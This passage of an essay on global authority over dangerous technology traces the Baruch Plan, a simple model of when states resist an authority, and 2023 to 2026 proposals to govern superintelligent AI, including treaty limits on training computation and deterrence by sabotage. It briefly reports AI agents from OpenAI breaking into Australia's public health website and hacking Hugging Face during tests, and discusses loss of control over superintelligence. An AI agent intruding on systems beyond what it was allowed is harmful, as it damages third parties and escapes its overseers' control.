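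Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better drafting to have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed intolerably dangerous to the Soviet government. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The two countries might also have found a fair exchange if they had been about equally strong.

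Later events give some support to the idea about equal strength. In 1987, when each side had many thousands of nuclear warheads, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors then spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither government had to fear that inspection would make a disarming attack possible, because both had missiles on submarines. Equal strength was not the only reason for the agreement, however, since Mikhail Gorbachev was a very different leader from Stalin. The United States also left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

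### A model of when a state resists

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a state has to choose between accepting a global authority and fighting to control it. Let V be the value of controlling the authority, p the state's chance of prevailing by force, q the share of influence it is guaranteed if it accepts, and c the cost of fighting. Fighting is worth pV − c on average, and accepting is worth qV. The state therefore resists if

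V(p − q) > c.

The table shows a state with an even chance of winning, and then changes one or two things at a time.

| Situation | V | p | q | c | V(p − q) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak authority | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Accepts |
| Powerful authority | 4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Resists |
| Powerful authority, stronger guarantees | 4 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.16 | Accepts |
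| Powerful authority, costlier war | 4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.60 | Accepts |
| Narrower powers | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Accepts |
| Stronger guarantees, but the state overrates its chances | 4 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Resists |

A guaranteed share that satisfies a state when the authority is weak may not satisfy it when the authority is powerful. In this example, the state needs a share of at least 0.30 if V is 1, 0.45 if V is 4 and 0.48 if V is 10.

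Two equal rivals are each sure of only 0.35 of the influence, and the remaining 0.3 will go to whoever ends up in charge. If each could be certain of half, neither would have any reason to fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is costly, there is usually some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. They may still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep to it or if they disagree about who would win. Disarmament makes trust harder, because a state that has given up its weapons can no longer fight if others break their promises.

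An expiry date would lower V, the value of controlling the authority. If controlling it for ten years is worth 1, controlling it for forty might be worth 4, so a state that trusted the expiry date might accept a ten-year authority but fight over a forty-year one.

Limiting the authority to a few matters also lowers V, but not by much if the authority has enough force to ignore the limits. Deudney's union, which has no central army, would lower V further.

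Nuclear weapons make war much more destructive, so they should make governments less willing to fight for control of an authority. They also make it more dangerous to force a government to join. The model leaves out this second effect because it is based on the assumption that the authority will be created unless somebody fights. In 1946, however, the Soviet Union stopped the Baruch Plan without fighting anyone.

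### Conquest or dominance by one power

According to Bostrom, one dominant superpower would be enough in theory, and in the model it could take charge without a war. A state with only a 4 per cent chance of winning would gain nothing by resisting an authority worth 4, even if it had no guaranteed influence, because its expected gain of 0.16 (4 × 0.04) is less than the 0.2 it would lose by fighting.

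China is the best historical example of lasting unity through conquest. Between 230 and 221 BC the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals, after more than two centuries of frequent war among the seven states. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, the first emperor had the country's weapons collected and melted down into bells and statues. Rebels overthrew his dynasty about 15 years after unification, much as Wendt would expect. But the Han dynasty, which won the civil war that followed, ruled for most of the next four centuries without treating its subjects as equals. Conquest can therefore produce a durable authority, but none of Qin's rivals had weapons that could destroy it.

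The United States had its best chance to dominate the nuclear age while it was the only country with atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe several American generals and writers who wanted to use that advantage. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet government accepted the Baruch Plan. The American government never tried this, because the public was tired of war and many officials were too confident of their lead and knew little about the Soviet programme. The United States also had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so an ultimatum might not have worked.

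Gaining dominance is the most dangerous part of this route. A rival that expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 per cent to 4 per cent has a strong reason to fight before that happens, and today it might have nuclear weapons. Even an easy victory might not produce a stable authority. Craig cites the war in Iraq as evidence that people resist foreign rule, whatever the occupier thinks of its own institutions.

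### Agreement after a catastrophe

A disaster can make governments consider plans they would normally dismiss. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed far more intrusion into national affairs than the UN Charter had a year earlier, yet it became the basis of official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb, memories of the war, the rebuilding of international institutions, and lobbying by scientists.

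The United Nations is the best evidence that agreement after a disaster can create a lasting institution. In 1945, fifty states settled the final text of the Charter in two months and gave the Security Council the legal power to authorize war. But they agreed to this only because the main victors each had a veto. A catastrophe changes the balance of power as well as people's opinions, and the countries that come out strongest have the least reason to accept an authority they cannot control.

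The willingness to try something radical may also fade before anyone can use it. By the middle of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control of atomic weapons. The Covid pandemic, which the World Health Organization estimated caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, had an even weaker effect. After more than three years of negotiations, the organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the agreement gives the organization no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. A worse disaster might persuade governments to go further, or it might leave too few working governments to negotiate.

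### Gradual growth of limited institutions

States give up the least power at the start if an authority is built slowly. The European Union has grown this way, though without taking control of its members' armies. For dangerous technology, the best example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with a small fraction of the powers that Baruch had wanted. It does not run its members' power stations or uranium plants and has no force of its own to punish anyone.

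The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors have gained authority over time without any state going to war over who should control the agency. At first they checked only the facilities and materials that particular agreements covered. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, extended their checks to all the nuclear material of members without nuclear weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and about 140 states have since brought it into force.

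This route tends to stop before the authority can disarm a powerful state. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The model may explain this pattern. Suppose each new agreement raises V by 0.2, while p, q and c stay at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2. The state accepts the first six agreements because V(p − q) reaches only 1.2 × 0.15 = 0.18, which is less than c. It resists the seventh because 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21, which is more than c. A government that foresees the later agreements may refuse much earlier. The authority can keep growing peacefully only if the guarantees become stronger along with its powers, and the risk of a catastrophe continues in the meantime.

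Gradual growth and agreement after a catastrophe could be combined. Bostrom recommends using times of relative peace to build stronger ways of resolving international disputes. If an inspection agency already has trained staff and a record of treating its members fairly, governments can give it more power after a disaster without designing it first. In 1946, governments had to design an inspectorate, agree on its powers and decide who would run it while the United States and the Soviet Union were losing trust in each other.

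## Superintelligent AI and proposals for global authority, 2023 to 2026

An inspection agency needs something it can count, as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. People who want international control of artificial intelligence usually propose counting specialized computer chips, because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them.

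Most of these proposals are meant to prevent or control superintelligence. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people at mental work, to come first. The older argument for global authority applies to both. Companies and governments may rush because each fears that another will succeed first, even if all of them would rather go slowly. Losing control of a superintelligence could also harm people in countries that had chosen not to build one.

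Nobody knows how likely this is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, but a much smaller chance would still be alarming.

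### A single developer for the whole world

One of the earliest plans would also move the most power above states. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making one international institution the only lawful developer of advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The paper suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

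Most AI companies rent their computers from cloud providers, which already track how much computing each customer uses. Member governments would order these providers to block any training run above the limit, and would check that other members were doing the same. Later, these governments would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

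The consortium would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore. Its scientists would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They would first try to build systems that were provably safe and no more capable than existing ones, and would stop if they failed. All members would share the benefits, which might begin with new medicines.

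The right to develop advanced AI would therefore pass from states to the consortium, but its members would keep control of the force that protected this monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how the members would vote, which was Stalin's main worry in 1946.

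The balance of power between the consortium and its members might also change. At first the members could cut off its electricity. If the consortium later built a superintelligence, they might no longer be able to stop it, and the consortium or whoever controlled it could become a singleton.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tries to address part of this danger. It also favours a monopoly on AGI, but only if the leading country cannot become a dictatorship, and it borrows much of its design from Intelsat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production among democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Spreading out these facilities makes it harder for one group to seize power but gives inspectors more places to watch.

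### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They would ban anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They argue that the ban has to be worldwide because if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

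Their draft treaty sets these limits on computation:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to improve a model that existed before the treaty.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may use only approved methods, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both give written permission.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

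The upper limit is the same as the one suggested for MAGIC, and some models in use in 2025 had already exceeded it. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities open to inspectors. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Breaking the ban with the largest group that could legally go unmonitored would therefore take a long time.

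More efficient methods could undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. The treaty would therefore also ban research that would make general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations, and whistleblowers would be offered asylum.

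This would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's cameras. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors would have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of people instead of eight billion. But monitoring so few people is enough only while dangerous AI requires a data centre. If home computers became powerful enough, superintelligence would be much closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes", and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor so many machines.

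A technical body would license training runs, maintain the list of approved methods and update the limits. It would answer to an Executive Council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. Both would also have to approve any surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Baruch had refused to let any country veto its own punishment. Scher and colleagues accept vetoes because they think no agreement can work without both countries, and they expect each to keep spying on the other.

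The technical body would have no army or police. Countries would first use sanctions and diplomacy, after which the draft allows "Protective Actions", including sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country with credible evidence of a violation could act without the Council's permission, and the other members promise not to treat its attack as aggression. A country may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of chips, and the others may still attack it if it tries to build a superintelligence.

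That promise is the weakest part of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. If China bombed an American data centre, or the United States bombed a Chinese one, having signed the treaty would do little to restrain the victim. The treaty would also treat other countries very differently from the two on the Council, which could agree between themselves to amend it for everyone. To Brazil or Nigeria, this would look a lot like joint rule by two great powers.

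Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse some of these powers, but argue that the present race is more dangerous because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps only one to ten people would control it. This is a good reason to fear the race, but it fits poorly with their main argument that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey. The more confident someone is in that argument, the less reason they have to worry about an all-powerful owner.

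They also admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, however, Andrea Miotti (2026), who helped write the MAGIC proposal, urged governments in September to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

Some politicians want to start with restrictions in their own countries (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause on advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban, but the government rejected the approach (Stan, 2026,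 *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Each state would enforce its own ban, so national bans like these could not stop a foreign developer.

### Shares in a company

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that ordinary companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The country where a company is based, probably the United States, would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Bostrom's 2019 paper, read alone, might suggest that he would favour a strong international body instead.

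The model comes in two versions. In one, several companies compete, much as they do now. In the other, the host government helps a single company get far ahead, for example by making it harder for competitors to buy chips. Foreign governments could own large stakes, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. In the earlier model of when a state resists, owning shares raises q, the influence a state is sure to have if it does not fight, so China would have less reason to sabotage a company it partly owned.

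Bostrom compares this with an AGI project run by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. American ownership would score about 0.96 even if every American owned an equal part. He estimates that ownership of company shares worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

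However, votes could be distributed much less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If the founders held 1 per cent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both kinds of share to be widely held, but founders and governments would have good reason to keep the 1,000-vote shares for themselves.

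He also mentions a way to stop the host government from seizing the company. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. If there were nine keyholders and the data centres needed approval from four, six countries would have to withhold approval to stop the project. This is close to Deudney's idea of sharing the launch codes for nuclear weapons. It would give other countries real power over the host, although the host could try to replace the mechanism that checks the keys.

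Bostrom thinks a project run by the United Nations might be fairer, but he doubts that the people who now have power and money would support it. Such a project might also be slow, and secrets would be hard to keep with staff from nearly 200 countries. He thinks it very unlikely that the United States and China would both close their own projects in favour of a joint one.

The paper therefore reflects a change in Bostrom's approach more than in his views. In 2019 he asked what would protect civilization from almost any dangerous invention, assuming that states could somehow be brought to accept it, whereas in 2025 he asked what powerful people might accept soon. He still welcomes international monitoring and rules, and he intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence. But a rival country could refuse to invest and instead build its own AGI, so the model would leave the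 world in what he had called the semi-anarchic default condition. In a preamble, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and writes that he is not proposing it with great conviction.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The last proposal needs no new institution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can restrain one another by threatening each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

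If the United States started an AI project that might let it dominate the world, China would fear both that the Americans might succeed and that they might lose control of what they built. It could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If the Americans expected this, they might not start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this situation. To make it safer, they want states to agree on the steps by which a conflict would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also propose tracking AI chips to keep them away from terrorists.

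The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear attack is obvious and the victim can retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state has to notice a dangerous project and stop it before it succeeds. If spies notice nine such projects in ten and sabotage stops eight in ten of those, 28 per cent will not be stopped. It is also unclear where ordinary research ends and a bid for dominance begins, so a state might attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one.

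*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as one part of a strategy but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably only slow AI down. If companies learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that fear of a rival's new weapon can make extreme measures look reasonable. They write that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which overstates his position.

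MAIM and the draft treaty both ultimately depend on one country attacking another's data centres. The treaty would add inspections, a shared definition of a violation and a promise not to retaliate. The table ranks the proposals by how much power they would shift from states to international bodies.

| Proposal | What it would ban or monopolize | Who would check | Who would enforce it | What would move above states |
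|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | All advanced AI development outside one consortium | Cloud providers and member states | Member states | The sole right to develop advanced AI |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Inspectors, a technical body and national spies | Member states, by force if necessary | Licensing and rule-making, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
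| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | Nothing, or in one version the host's rivals to a single company | The host government and shareholders | The host government, perhaps with foreign keyholders | Very little |
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Bids for dominance, without a formal ban | National spies | Rival states | Nothing |

None of the four proposals would give a global body its own means of force. MAGIC and the treaty would create authorities above states, but those authorities would depend on their members to punish anyone who disobeyed.

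### The American refusal

The US government opposes even a weak global authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). A year later President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

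In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that decisions about AI should be local because countries have different needs, and that bureaucracy and central control would prevent people from benefiting from it. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) explains that the administration's opposition is also strategic, since it does not want Russia and China to shape the rules and prefers to maintain American dominance.

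The argument for local decisions applies well to the use of AI in schools and hospitals, but less well to dangerous experiments, whose effects can cross borders. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into the website of Australia's public health system, and no Australian law could have controlled how the company tested its agents.

The strategic argument resembles Gromyko's objection to an authority that he expected the United States to dominate. But the United States, which had the technological lead in both periods, proposed international control in 1946 and was its main opponent in 2026.

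The American position still leaves room for cooperation between governments. In 2025 Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system. In October 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the United States would propose to China a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a similar system, a hotline, which gave neither side authority over the other.

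### Thiel's warning about fear

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, objects that fear of catastrophe is the most likely route to a tyrannical world government. He made this argument in lectures and interviews, including one with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025.

Thiel presents the argument in Christian terms. Armageddon is the final war described in the Bible, and Christian tradition adds the Antichrist, whom Thiel interprets as the ruler of a single world state. Older stories about the Antichrist never explained convincingly why people would submit to him, but Thiel thinks weapons and technology now provide an explanation. A would-be ruler could talk constantly about nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI, and promise "peace and safety" to a frightened public. People would then accept a government able to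 control every computer, and that government would stop most technological progress to stay in power.

Apart from its theology, Thiel's argument resembles Caplan's warning about calls for unity against global threats. Thiel adds that the people calling for such a government may be sincere. He does not deny the dangers, and he wants to avoid both them and a world government, but he thinks people worry far too little about the government.

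Thiel is right about how opponents of a world government might be persuaded to give in. Bostrom himself expected people to accept total surveillance more readily after terrorists had destroyed a few cities. But a warning can be true even if a tyrant could exploit it. Thiel's argument also covers only one route to tyranny. A company or government that won the race to superintelligence might not need anyone's consent, and the treaty is partly meant to prevent that. In the interview, Douthat pointed out that a future tyrant might find Palantir's products very useful.

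So far, governments have responded to fear much less than one would expect from Thiel's argument. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. What followed at the United Nations in September included a warning from a scientific panel, a call for "responsible pacing" and a declaration by 22 countries that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). No government offered to give up any authority, though a much worse incident might change that.

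### Where matters stood in December 2026

At the end of 2026, no worldwide body could enforce rules on AI, and none of the main official plans would create one. The European Union is a regional exception, since its AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which SpaceDaily compares to the panel that advises governments on climate change. The Assembly also set up a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can warn governments and the dialogue lets them talk to each other, but neither can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, but governments would still have to negotiate it.

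The Security Council could in principle do more, because its decisions bind all members. On 23 September 2026 it heard from the heads of several AI companies and from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the panel. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests. Bengio asked for a common way to report incidents and for agreements to make AI safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for shared standards for measuring AI's abilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways for states to verify what others were doing.

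The permanent members disagreed about how far global governance of AI should go. France wanted a global system for governing AI, and Kratsios rejected a pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to a Chinese report of the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The American veto alone can block a binding decision.

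In July 2025 China proposed its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and technical standards and to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. He did not propose giving it power to punish states.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Such tools might one day help inspectors verify a treaty, but the signatories left it to governments to decide whether to adopt one.

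In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan would give the US government power over companies, including Amodei's own, without creating any authority above that government.

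On 29 September 2026, Trump and company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a critical account, that the signatories called the commitment "morally binding". Görgen adds that the auditors report to each company's own board, and that no public authority receives their reports or can punish a company for breaking the commitment.
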